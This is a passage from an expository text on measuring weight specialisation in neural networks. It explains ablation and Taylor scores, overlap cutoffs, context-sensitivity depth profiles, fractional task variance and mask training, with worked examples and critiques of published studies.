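The drawback of ablation is the amount of computation it requires. One run per image gives activity scores for all the weights at once, whereas ablation needs a separate run per image for every weight. Scoring the 1,368 weights in the digit network's trunk on 1,000 images therefore takes 1,368,000 runs, plus 1,000 with the intact network. A network with ten million weights would need about ten billion runs on the same number of images.

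A first-order Taylor estimate is much cheaper. It uses the gradient, ∂*f*/∂*w*, which is the rate at which the output changes when the weight changes very slightly. Removing a weight means moving it from *w* to 0, so if the output kept changing at the same rate all the way, it would change by *w* × ∂*f*/∂*w*. Squaring and averaging gives

*T*(*w*) = *w*² × mean over images of ‖∂*f*/∂*w*‖².

One backward pass computes the gradients of a single output for all the weights. Ten outputs would normally need ten passes per image, but Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving each output a random plus or minus sign and adding them up. If two outputs have gradients *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>, the square of the signed sum is *g*<sub>1</sub>² + *g*<sub>2</sub>² ± 2*g*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>2</sub>. The last term is positive as often as it is negative, so it averages to zero over many random choices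 of sign. Random signs also let one pass cover a whole batch of images. Shi and colleagues profiled their fully connected networks with four sets of signs per batch, and the estimate and the ablation score led to similar conclusions about which weights serve which rule.

In a convolutional layer, the Taylor estimate is closely related to activity. A weight's gradient is the sum, over all positions, of its input multiplied by the effect of the filter's total at that position on the output. The ordinary activity score replaces this effect with 1 everywhere, and the version with active positions replaces it with 1 where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere. Only the Taylor estimate includes what later layers do with the signal, so for naming digits it is near zero for the weights behind any channel that the digit head does not use, however active those weights are.

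The stripes show where all these scores differ. To simplify the arithmetic, the table uses the filter's own channel as the output and averages over positions.

| Score | Left weight, vertical stripes | Left weight, horizontal stripes | Right weight, vertical stripes | Right weight, horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activity at active positions | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
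| Taylor estimate | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

Removing one of the right weights has no effect on the vertical stripes. On the horizontal stripes, it stops the columns from cancelling out wherever that weight is over a white pixel. The total there rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so the channel changes from 0 to 0.5 at half the positions, and the mean squared change is 0.125. The Taylor estimate is zero because a very small change in the weight leaves the total below zero, so ReLU still outputs zero. Here, the left weight matters only for vertical stripes and the right weight only for horizontal ones, and of the four scores only ablation shows this.

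Ablation can also fail when the network has redundant weights. Suppose two identical filters each output 1 when they find an edge, and a later unit computes ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) from their outputs *a* and *b*. When there is an edge, the unit outputs 0. It still outputs 0 if either weight is removed, but outputs 1 if both are. Each weight therefore has an ablation score of zero on images with an edge. The Taylor estimate is also zero, but the activity score ranks both weights highly, which describes them better here. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that scoring single weights may miss such redundant pathways.

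The ranking also depends on what the researcher measures after removing a weight. Accuracy is a poor choice because removing one weight in a thousand rarely changes the network's top answer. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is very small when a network identifies nearly every digit correctly and confidently, and so are its gradients. Small values are harder to rank reliably, and comparing raw scores between two tasks may suggest that the easier one hardly uses the network. Measuring the output values avoids this, but their scale may also differ between tasks, so Shi and colleagues also computed each score divided by the task's average squared output. This division doesn't change the ranking within a task.

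Some pruning methods use gradients to score weights or filters. *Beyond Size* (2023) scores each weight in a language model by multiplying its size by the size of its gradient over many samples, and optionally adds a term based on the input. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) scores whole filters by how strongly a small change in their output would affect the score for one class. It keeps all the filters in the early layers and selects only among those in later layers, so its results can't show whether early filters specialise.

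### The choice of cutoff

The 10% cutoff in the invented example was arbitrary, and the overlap depends on it. At a cutoff of 100%, every pair of tasks shares all its weights. At 1%, each set in a layer of 1,000 weights has ten, and replacing one weight in one of two identical sets lowers their IoU from 1 to 0.82. A fixed percentage also gives every task a set of the same size, even if one task needs far fewer weights.

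The alternative is to keep enough weights to account for a certain share of the signal. Dekhovich and colleagues did this for each unit or filter, usually with a share of 90% or 95%. The sets can then differ in size, which limits their IoU. If a set of 50 weights lies entirely inside a set of 100, the IoU is only 0.5, even though the task with the smaller set uses no weights of its own. It is therefore useful to also report the set sizes and the share of the smaller set that lies in the larger one. A curve of the rescaled overlap at several cutoffs is more informative than any single value. If two tasks look separate at 5% but not at 10% or 20%, the separation probably depends on a few weights near the cutoff.

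In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of the cutoff in convolutional networks. They wanted to detect images altered slightly to fool a classifier. For each image, they started from the output unit for the predicted class and found the smallest set of inputs whose products *w* × *x* added up to a given fraction of the unit's value. They repeated this for each selected unit, layer by layer, back to the image. With a fraction of 0.3, the sets were about a tenth as large as with 1.0. They could detect altered images almost equally well with any fraction from 0.5 to 1.0, so a cutoff can greatly change the size of a set without much effect on its usefulness for a particular purpose.

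### What such sets have shown

Qiu and colleagues merged the sets for all the correctly classified images of each class and compared the classes by IoU. In LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the average IoU between two classes was about 0.5. The digit 1 overlapped least with the others, with an IoU of about 0.35, while 5 and 8 had an IoU of 0.6. At the same cutoff, the merged set for all ten digits contained 13.8% of the network's connections. The digits share far more connections than chance would produce, since no single digit's set can be larger than the merged set, and two random sets of that size, spread evenly over the network, would have an IoU of only 0.07.

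It is less clear that the other half shows specialisation. Qiu and colleagues counted connections rather than weights, and a convolutional weight makes a separate connection at every position. A 1 fills a narrow strip in the middle of the image and a 0 surrounds that strip, so the two digits use different connections even where they use the same filters. Qiu and colleagues also don't report the IoU between two halves of the images of one digit, so there is no same-digit ceiling to compare with 0.5. Each set of connections also starts from a different output unit, so some of the difference comes from the output layer's weights.

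A further experiment addresses the first of these problems. Qiu and colleagues compared the classes' sets of weights and sets of connections over the course of a ResNet's training. The overlap between classes rose at first. Then the overlap in weights fell while the overlap in connections stayed about the same, and the overlap in weights kept falling in the last phase of training. Position can't explain this change, since the images were the same throughout. The network was apparently learning to use different weights for different classes, although this comparison still includes the output layer.

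The choice of classes also has a strong influence. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) applied much the same method to units instead of connections. For ten classes chosen at random from the 1,000 in the large photograph collection ImageNet, the average similarity between classes was 36.2% in AlexNet and 37.6% in ResNet-50. For the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10, it was 61.2% in ResNet-18. Gan and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs, being more alike. The similar results for AlexNet and ResNet-50 suggest that the type of network alone doesn't explain the difference, but the image size and the number of training classes also differed. A merged set includes every unit that was important for at least one image, so it is more sensitive to unusual images than an average would be. The merged sets stopped growing much after about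 100 images, which gives a rough idea of how many images each class needs.

A large share of weights can serve many tasks. Dekhovich, Tax and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Prune-and-Select*, divided ImageNet into ten tasks of 100 classes each and trained a ResNet-18 on them in sequence. After each task, they used the pruning score from *Neural network relief* to select the weights to keep for it. In the end, 35% of the weights were kept for all ten tasks, about 50% for at least nine, and about 85% for at least two.

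Chance alone would not produce this pattern if all weights were equally likely to be chosen. Ten independent random sets of equal size would share 35% of the weights only if each set contained 90% of the network. In that case, 74% of the weights would be in at least nine sets, and practically all of them in at least two. The actual counts are more spread out, with some weights in every set and others in very few. This may be partly because the sets filled some layers more than others. Dekhovich and colleagues also froze the weights they had selected for earlier tasks, so later tasks could use those weights but not change them. The overlap therefore shows how useful the old weights were to new tasks, not how a network would divide its weights if it learned all ten tasks together.

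## Measuring how much each layer depends on context

The overlap between two rankings shows how much a layer's use of its weights depends on the task. Researchers can also measure how much it depends on other contexts. A context is the condition that varies in a test, such as the class of input or the part of the image. A layer's context sensitivity is how much its activations or use of weights change between contexts, relative to how much they change within one context. Measuring it for every layer gives a depth profile, which shows where in the network any specialisation begins.

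Researchers don't agree on a formula for context dependence. Some measure how far a layer's activations move when the context changes, while others measure whether single units vary more in one context than in another. The change in weight rankings can also serve as a measure. These methods measure different things, so they can give different results for how context dependence varies with depth.

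### How far the activations move

If only the context changes and the rest of the input stays the same, any change in a layer's activations is due to the context. Let *v* be the list of activations before the change and *w* the list after it. The distance between them, relative to their size, is

|*v* − *w*| / √(|*v*| |*w*|),

where the bars stand for the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The result is 0 if nothing changes. It is about 1.41 if the two lists are equally long and have no active units in common.

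An informal experiment, posted as a comment on the forum LessWrong, used this formula on networks trained with pairs of handwritten digits side by side. Some networks had to output the sum of the two digits, *x* + *y*. Others had to output *ax* + *by*, where *a* and *b* were whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every ten epochs, with both set to 1 for the last ten of the 100 epochs. The commenter wanted to know whether the varying goal would make the network process the two digits in separate parts. If it did, replacing one digit should leave many activations unchanged. With one digit fixed and the other varied, the distance averaged about 0.68 ± 0.02 for the fixed sum and 0.55 ± 0.05 for the varying goal, over about four runs each. Once or twice, a network with the varying goal failed to learn.

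This is weak evidence. The comment doesn't describe the architecture, except to say that the second-to-last layer had two units, so the networks may not have been convolutional. It also gives only one figure for each type of training, with none for individual layers, and the commenter was dissatisfied with the measure.

The distance doesn't show how the change is distributed among units. Suppose three units output (2, 1, 0), and a new right-hand digit changes this to (2, 0, 1). The strongest unit's output stays the same. If the output changes to (1, 2, 0) instead, both active units have responded to the new digit. The distance is 0.63 in both cases. A perfectly modular network could also score higher than either of the averages in the experiment. Its distance would be 1 if half the units served each digit, both halves were equally active, and a new digit activated entirely different units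 within its half. The drop from 0.68 to 0.55 therefore shows that the varying goal changed something, but not that it produced modules.

### From raw values to a depth profile

A researcher can apply the same formula to one layer at a time. In this invented example, the context is the ink colour in the digit network. The researcher takes an image of a red 7, recolours it blue, and records each channel's average over all positions. The researcher also compares the red 7 with a red 2 to see how much the layer changes within one context. The table shows two channels from each layer.

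| Layer | Red 7 | Blue 7 | Red 2 | Distance, new colour | Distance, new digit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 1.5 | 0.7, 2.4 | 2.4, 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.5, 2.0 | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.4, 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

In layer 1, the new colour changes the two channels by 1.3 and 0.9, so |*v* − *w*| is √(1.69 + 0.81) = 1.58. Both lists have a length of 2.5, so the distance is 1.58 / 2.5 = 0.63. The ratio in the last column is the context sensitivity, which is 0 if the layer ignores colour and 1 if colour and digit matter equally.

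This zero point only holds when the context can change while the content stays the same. If the two contexts are separate datasets, such as digits and clothes, images from different contexts always differ in content too. The ratio then compares pairs from different datasets with pairs from the same dataset, and a layer that doesn't distinguish between the datasets scores about 1.

One trio of images is not enough, so the researcher averages each distance over many images before dividing. Repeating the procedure for networks trained from five seeds might give these ratios:

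| Layer | Five seeds | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6, 1.9, 1.7, 2.0, 1.8 | 1.8 | ±0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 | ±0.15 |

The interval is the standard deviation of the five values, divided by √5 and multiplied by 2.78, the usual factor for five values. The sample size is five however many images the researcher uses, because thousands of pairs from one network don't show how another network would turn out. Since both layers belong to the same network, it is best to compute the drop between them separately for each seed. The drop averages 1.3 ± 0.3, which is clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

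The meaning of this profile depends on how untrained networks score. If they scored 1.8 in layer 1 and 1.6 in layer 2, training would have reduced the second layer's sensitivity to colour and left the first layer's unchanged. A ratio of 1.8 would still not make the first layer a module for colour, because the same channels may also carry all the shape information the network needs.

### Fractional task variance

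To find out whether single units favour one task, researchers often use task variance, the variance of a unit's activation over the inputs of a task. If a unit has variance *V*<sub>A</sub> on task A and *V*<sub>B</sub> on task B, its fractional task variance is

(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>) / (*V*<sub>A</sub> + *V*<sub>B</sub>).

A value of 1 means the unit varies only on task A, −1 that it varies only on task B, and 0 that it varies equally on both. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023), a study of working memory in recurrent networks, plots the values for all units as a histogram. If the histogram leans towards one end, most units vary more on the same task. A single peak in the middle means most units vary about equally on both. Two peaks at opposite ends would suggest separate groups of units.

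Measuring a channel's variance can lead to a different conclusion from measuring its activity. Suppose a channel's average alternates between 1 and 3 on images of digits, but is always 5 on images of clothes. The channel is more active on clothes, yet its variance is 1 on digits and 0 on clothes, so its fractional task variance is 1. This makes sense because an output that never changes can't help the network tell a coat from a shoe.

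When two tasks use the same images, every unit in the trunk scores 0. Networks that receive an instruction along with the image don't have this limitation, such as the recurrent network in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018), whose units could respond differently to the same picture under different instructions. The researchers used 256 examples for each task, and excluded tasks with accuracy below 90% and units whose variances added up to less than 0.01. Excluding nearly silent units matters because their fraction divides one tiny number by another, so noise alone can make them look fully specialised.

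Noise also affects a layer's score, which is usually the mean absolute value of its units' fractions. This mean is above zero even if no unit has a preference. With normally distributed activations and no preferences, it would be about 0.05 for 256 independent images per task and 0.26 for ten. A layer's score should therefore be compared with the score from two random halves of one task's images.

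Studies of recurrent networks handle the variances differently. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* computes them separately for each period of a task, such as when the network sees a stimulus or has to remember it. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies the fraction to normalised variances. Dividing both of a unit's variances by the same number doesn't change the fraction, but dividing each task's variances by that task's average does. If clothes cause twice as much variance as digits in every channel, the raw fractions for digits against clothes are all −0.33, but dividing by the task averages makes them 0. This correction helps find units that stand out within their layer, but it hides a preference shared by the whole layer.

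A high fractional task variance doesn't prove that a unit is useful. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) points out that a unit can vary strongly on one task because it picks up noise. That study trained only the biases of fully connected networks, keeping the random weights fixed, and still found groups of units that were selective for single image-classification tasks.

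Saha and colleagues compared the fraction with the results of removing units from their recurrent networks. For one pair of tasks, the fraction's average size was 0.74 in networks that used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and they classed 74% of those networks' units as specialised. In networks that used tanh, the average was 0.39 and they classed 30% of units as specialised. When they removed units according to their fractions, the softplus networks scored 0.59 for double dissociation and the tanh networks scored 0.00. Removing the tanh units that looked specialised caused too much damage to the other task to count as evidence of a module. A depth profile based on this fraction can also miss modules that lie along directions in activation space rather than in individual units.

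### Selectivity and invariance in convolutional networks

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, developed a measure that works when both tasks use the same images. Their convolutional networks had to name an object's category, such as the model of a car, and the direction from which it was seen. For every unit, they computed the average activation for each combination of category and viewpoint and arranged these averages in a grid. The unit's selectivity for category is

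(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is its average for the category it prefers and *b* its average for all the others. Its invariance to viewpoint is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest averages across viewpoints of the preferred category. The specialisation score is the square root of selectivity times invariance.

The specialisation score needs both selectivity and invariance. With two car models and two viewpoints, a unit that outputs 1 for the first model from either viewpoint and 0 for the second model has a specialisation score of 1. A unit that outputs 1 only for the first model seen from the front also has a selectivity of 1, because its average output is 0.5 for that model and 0 for the other. But its output for the first model falls from 1 to 0 when the viewpoint changes, so its invariance and specialisation score are both 0.

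In the last convolutional layer of networks with a shared trunk, Madan and colleagues found that about half the units specialised in category and half in viewpoint, though the proportion depended on how heavily each task was weighted in training. Their method labels every unit by whichever selectivity is higher, so the even split doesn't by itself show two distinct groups. The specialisation scores are more informative. They were higher when each task had its own network, and they increased when the training images covered more combinations of category and viewpoint. Accuracy on combinations missing from the training images followed the same pattern, but Madan and colleagues didn't remove the specialised units to test whether they were responsible for it.

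They also report that specialisation builds up from layer to layer. *Stochastic Filter Groups for Multi-Task CNNs* (2019) found a similar pattern in networks that learned which filters to share between two tasks and which to reserve for one. In one network trained on faces and another trained on prostate scans, the first layer shared all its filters, and later layers reserved more of them. But these networks had an explicit mechanism for dividing their filters, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the same division.

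The profile also depends on the tasks. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (2017) trained AlexNet on a pair of related tasks and on a pair of unrelated ones, and estimated how much each layer's features contributed to each task. Layers 2 to 5 contributed much more equally to both tasks when the tasks were related.

### Change in weight rankings

The third quantity is a context sensitivity equal to 1 minus the rescaled overlap between the top-ranked weights for two tasks. It is 0 when the weights for the two tasks overlap as much as those for two halves of the same task, and 1 when they overlap no more than expected by chance. In the earlier example, the rescaled overlap was 0.625, so the context sensitivity is 0.375.

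Each layer needs its own same-task ceiling. Suppose a second layer has the same overlap between tasks as the first, but two halves of the same task share only 70 of its top 100 weights instead of 90. Its sensitivity is 0.17, but without the ceiling this noisier layer would look as dependent on the task as the first.

This measure shows whether two tasks rely on the same weights, but only if the ranking is based on importance. Activity rankings mostly reflect the input channels, so a profile based on them lags one layer behind.

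### Background context in agricultural networks

A depth profile may use the word "context" in a different sense. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026), Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi studied convolutional networks that classify photographs of crops, weeds and flowers. Earlier work had shown that such networks can often classify small patches that contain little or nothing of the plant. On one two-class dataset, the networks reached 91% accuracy from patches alone, compared with 50% by guessing.

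Dalal and colleagues took patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and centre of each image, enlarged them to the networks' input size, and recorded the average activation of each channel. They did this for five datasets and four architectures, at three depths they call mid, mid-deep and deep. In VGG16, for example, they used the last convolutional layer of the third, fourth and fifth blocks. They didn't examine any early layers.

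From each layer, they selected 50 channels whose activity varied strongly and correlated with the network's confidence. They described each image patch by measuring properties such as edges and texture. For each channel, a search program then looked for a rule, such as a certain range of edge strength, that separated patches that activated the channel strongly from those that activated it weakly. They tested each rule on images they had set aside. A rule passed if the channel was significantly more active on matching patches and the difference was at least medium in size.

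Of 48,013 rules tested, 27.4% passed. The average pass rate fell from 40.2% at the mid depth to 26.9% at the mid-deep depth and 12.0% at the deep depth.

These figures concern background context rather than task context, since each network had one task and the comparison was between different patches. They show how often simple visual properties explain a channel's response to patches that are mostly background. They do not measure how much a layer depends on the background, because a deep channel could depend on it heavily and still fail the test if no simple measurement captures what the channel responds to. The datasets also suggest that the pass rate and dependence on background differ. The rate was 19.2% for cassava leaves, where the networks depended strongly on background, and 40.5% for sugarcane leaves, where they depended on it only moderately.

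The choice of measurements also exaggerates the drop with depth. The researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families of measurements to test in which layers. As a result, they tested edges and Gabor filters (detectors for stripes of a certain width and angle) only at the mid depth, and these had the highest pass rates, 64.5% and 60.9%. The fairest comparison uses a family tested at all three depths. For Tamura texture, which covers coarseness, contrast and direction, the rate fell from 55.2% to 46.6% to 33.6%, a much less steep decline than the overall figures suggest.

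### What distorts a depth profile

Differences between layers, such as width, can affect the measurements whether or not the network has modules. Unless the distance between activations is divided by the length of the lists, it doubles when a layer has four times as many similar channels. Selecting a fixed number of channels takes a smaller share of a wider layer. Dalal and colleagues' 50 channels were about a fifth of the 256 in VGG16's mid layer, but only one in 40 of the 2,048 in the deep layers of two other architectures. A stricter selection in deeper layers can change the profile by itself.

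The scale of the activations matters because a few strong channels can dominate the distance. A constant background level shrinks the distance. If someone added 10 to every channel in layer 1 of the ink example, the distance for a new colour would fall from 0.63 to 0.10, although the channels would carry the same information. The distance for a new digit would shrink by about the same factor, so the ratio would still be about 1.77.

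Rescaling every channel to the same range prevents strong channels from dominating, but it amplifies weak ones. Madan and colleagues divided each unit's activations by their maximum and then rescaled its grid of averages to run from 0 to 1. A unit whose averages ran from 0.50 to 0.51 would end up with the same range as one whose averages ran from 0 to 1, so noise could make the first unit look selective.

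Many convolutional networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations. During training, batch normalisation, a common type, subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. In normal use, it uses fixed averages from training instead. If a researcher leaves the network in training mode and runs digits and clothes in separate batches, every channel that varies at all will have nearly the same variance over all images and positions for both tasks. Its fractional task variance will be close to 0, whatever the network has learned. Even with fixed averages, measurements before and after such a layer can differ, so the researcher should measure at the same point in every block.

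When the context is another part of the image, later layers can look more sensitive to it because their receptive fields are larger. With two digits side by side, a change in the right digit can affect 29 of the 56 columns in the first layer's channels and 16 of the 28 in the second layer's. The share rises from 52% to 57% without any training, and it would keep rising in a deeper network. Averaging each channel over all positions doesn't fully remove this effect, but measuring an untrained network with the same layers shows how large it is.

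A layer's closeness to the heads mainly distorts profiles based on importance. In the digit network, the heads alone can make second-layer channels look specialised, even if the trunk has learned nothing. Each first-layer weight affects a channel that feeds all 16 second-layer filters, so the differences between the heads partly average out, and the first layer looks less task-specific than the second. To measure this distortion, the researcher can train only the heads on a trunk with random weights and compute the same profile.

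The number of classes in each task may also matter. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* conjectures that a task with 200 classes took up a larger fraction of AlexNet's units than the task trained alongside it. A preference for one task in the last layers may then reflect how many classes that task has, so a fair test would give both tasks the same number, as Madan and colleagues did.

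## Training masks to find the weights a task needs

Activity rankings and importance scores assess weights one at a time, so they can't show whether the top-ranked weights could perform a task together. A weight mask, the list of zeros and ones that Béna and Goodman also used, selects a whole set of weights at once. Csordás and colleagues developed a way to train such masks on a network that already performs several tasks. They freeze the network's weights and search for a small set that can still perform one of the tasks. They repeat the search for the other tasks and compare the sets.

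### How mask training works

The digit network's trunk has 1,368 weights, so there are 2<sup>1368</sup> possible masks, a 412-digit number and far too many to try. Ordinary training can't adjust a mask directly either, because it changes numbers slightly, and a mask contains only zeros and ones.

Csordás and colleagues therefore give each weight an adjustable number *l*, called a logit, which sets the probability that the mask keeps the weight:

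*P*(keep) = σ(*l*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*l*</sup>).

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%. Every weight starts at 90%, a logit of about 2.2. To sample a mask, the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each weight, *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub>, and calculates

*s* = σ((*l* − log(log *U*<sub>1</sub> / log *U*<sub>2</sub>)) / *τ*).

This formula is the Gumbel-sigmoid. If *s* is above 0.5, the mask value *b* is 1 and the weight stays. Otherwise *b* is 0. The random term is distributed so that *s* exceeds 0.5 with probability exactly σ(*l*). The temperature *τ* affects how close *s* tends to be to 0 or 1 but not this probability, so the researchers set it to 1.

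The network then runs with each weight *w* replaced by *w*′ = *w* × *b*. Using *s* directly as the mask would make training easier, but it would also rescale the weights, and a network with thousands of rescaled weights may compute something the original network did not.

The next step is to find out how each logit should change. The value *b* jumps from 0 to 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator gets around this by using *b* when the network runs and the gradient of *s* when computing the update:

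∂*L*/∂*l* ≈ (∂*L*/∂*w*′) × *w* × *s*(1 − *s*) / *τ*,

where *L* is the loss on the chosen task. Finally, a penalty of *α* times the sum of all the logits pushes every logit down by the same amount at each step. Without it, the mask would have little reason to remove weights that do no harm. After training, the final mask keeps the weights whose logits are above 0. Most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, so this cutoff affects few weights.

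### One weight through two updates

Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a logit of 2.2, the penalty *α* is 0.01, and the learning rate, which multiplies every update, is 1. The random numbers are 0.5 and 0.8. Then log *U*<sub>1</sub> / log *U*<sub>2</sub> is 3.11, and its logarithm is 1.13. This gives *s* = σ(1.07) = 0.74, so the weight stays. Suppose also that ∂*L*/∂*w*′ is 0.4, which means a smaller weight would reduce the loss. The estimated gradient is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.038, and adding the penalty gives 0.048. The logit drops to 2.152, which lowers the probability of keeping the weight from 90.0% to 89.6%.

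On the next batch, the random numbers are 0.01 and 0.9, so *s* is 0.16 and the mask removes the weight. Suppose the network does worse without it, and ∂*L*/∂*w*′ is −0.6. The gradient is −0.6 × 0.5 × 0.14 = −0.041, or −0.031 with the penalty, and the logit rises to 2.183, so a weight can recover even while it is switched off.

If a weight never affects the task, only the penalty changes its logit, which would fall from 2.2 to 0 in 220 steps. In practice, the researchers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, and apply four to eight masks to different parts of each batch to reduce the noise from sampling.

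### Comparing and inverting masks

Csordás and colleagues compare two masks by intersection over union (IoU) and by intersection over minimum (IoMin), which is the number of weights the masks share divided by the number in the smaller mask. IoMin is 1 whenever one mask lies within the other, however much their sizes differ. A low IoU with a high IoMin means that one task mostly uses a subset of the other's weights. If both values are low, the tasks use mostly different weights.

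Csordás and colleagues trust accuracy more than mask overlap. One test applies the mask for task A and measures accuracy on both tasks. If accuracy falls only on task B, the mask has left out weights that B needs. The other test inverts the mask, which removes the weights A needed and keeps the rest. If the network then fails at A but can still do B, B doesn't depend on A's weights. When the two tasks share even a few essential weights, inverting either mask removes them, and the network may fail at both tasks. The researchers acknowledge that inversion is therefore suitable only for finding entirely separate sets of weights.

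### Addition and multiplication

Their first experiment used a fully connected network and an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. Both learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and two more inputs indicated which one to perform. The fully connected network had five layers, with 2,000 units in each hidden layer.

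In both networks, the masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU could not exceed 1 / 3.8 = 0.26 even if multiplication used every weight that addition used. The low overall IoU is therefore partly due to the difference in mask size.

With the addition mask, the fully connected network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. The LSTM mostly output neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

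A second experiment tested whether networks reuse the same weights when they perform the same operation on different inputs. The networks received four numbers and had to add the first two and the last two, with separate input and output units for each sum. One adder could in principle compute both sums. Because a fully connected network can't use the same weights for two sums at once, the researchers gave it one pair at a time and set the other pair's inputs to zero.

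The masks again shared few weights, even in the middle layers. They couldn't share any in the first and last layers, because each sum had its own input and output units. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs after inverting each mask. Guessing would give about 1%.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that operation | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Addition | 13% | 69% |
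| Fully connected | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Fully connected | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Fully connected | Second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | First sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Second sum | 2% | 99% |

The two sums come close to a double dissociation, but addition and multiplication don't. If networks grouped weights by function, we would expect the opposite, because the two sums are the same function while addition and multiplication are different functions. Csordás and colleagues conclude that how much tasks share weights depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on what the network has to compute.

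To check that this wasn't only due to the separate input and output weights, they inverted just the hidden layers' masks and kept every input and output weight that either sum needed. After losing the first sum's hidden weights, the fully connected network again scored much lower on the first sum (7%) than on the second (62%). But when they left the input and output layers unmasked, accuracy stayed around 90% on both sums after the same kind of inversion. The weights in a mask can therefore be sufficient for a task without being necessary, apparently because the network contained several subnetworks that could do each sum and the mask contained only one of them.

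Masks can also detect weights that tasks share. The researchers copied the first sum's input and output weights over those of the second, so that the hidden layers had to process both sums the same way. They then trained new masks, which shared almost all of the hidden weights.

### Leaving out one class of photographs

Csordás and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Their simple network has four convolutional layers with 32, 64, 128 and 256 three-by-three filters. It then averages each channel over all positions, like the digit network, and passes the 256 averages to an output layer. They trained it with and without dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. They also used ResNet-110, a much deeper network, which reached 93% accuracy on images outside the training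 set.

They trained 11 masks for each network. The control mask was trained on all ten classes and showed which weights the network needed. Each of the other ten masks left out one class. A weight used only to recognize airplanes, for example, should be in the control mask but not in the mask trained without airplanes.

A mask trained without airplanes could cut every connection to the airplane output. To prevent this, the researchers gave all ten masks the control mask's output layer, so any difference had to come from the convolutional layers.

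They compared the masks using confusion matrices, tables that count how often the network gives each answer for each true class. For example, given 100 airplanes, a network with the control mask might label 90 as airplanes, 4 as birds and 6 as ships. With the mask trained without airplanes, it might label 40 as airplanes, 30 as birds and 30 as ships. Subtracting the first row from the second gives −50, +26 and +24, so the network recognizes 50 fewer airplanes, mislabeling 26 more as birds and 24 more as ships.

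In the simple network with dropout, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, depending on the class. Without dropout, the drops were smaller by "roughly 30%-40%", though the paper is unclear about whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the drop with dropout. In ResNet-110, the drops reached almost 100%. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell only slightly, possibly because of noise from sampling the masks.

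The networks mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Trucks and cars were closely linked too, perhaps because both have tires and appear on roads. Removing the weights for cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa. The changes were similar in all three networks, so they probably depend more on the photographs than on the architecture.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the convolutional layers depend heavily on weights that serve a single class. The result surprised them because researchers had generally assumed that image classifiers rely on shared features. The evidence shows that a network can classify nine classes without many of the weights it needs for the tenth.

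It is less certain that those weights were exclusive to the tenth class before masking began. Training the mask on nine classes favors masks that keep the network from answering "airplane", since that answer is always wrong. Fixing the output layer blocks the easiest way to do this, but the mask can still remove convolutional weights that raise the airplane score. Some of these weights may also have helped with other classes, but removing them helped more. The improvement on dogs when cats were missing fits this explanation, because a network that rarely answers "cat" will mistake fewer dogs for cats. If the loss excluded the missing class's output during mask training, it would no longer favor lowering that class's score.

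The fixed output layer can also create exclusive weights in the layer before it. If the output layer uses one of the 256 channels only for airplanes, all 1,152 weights of that channel's filter serve only airplanes, whatever the filter detects. The last convolutional layer contains 76% of the simple network's convolutional weights, so it could account for much of the effect. The published drops are for whole networks, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from this layer.

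### Masks on networks that never learned

A trained mask may also build a new subnetwork instead of finding an existing one. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) tested masks on networks with random weights. Masks chosen by a simple rule raised accuracy from chance (10%) to 80% on handwritten digits and 24% on CIFAR-10. The same researchers also learned a probability of keeping each weight, much as Csordás and colleagues did later. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) reports that this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65.4%.

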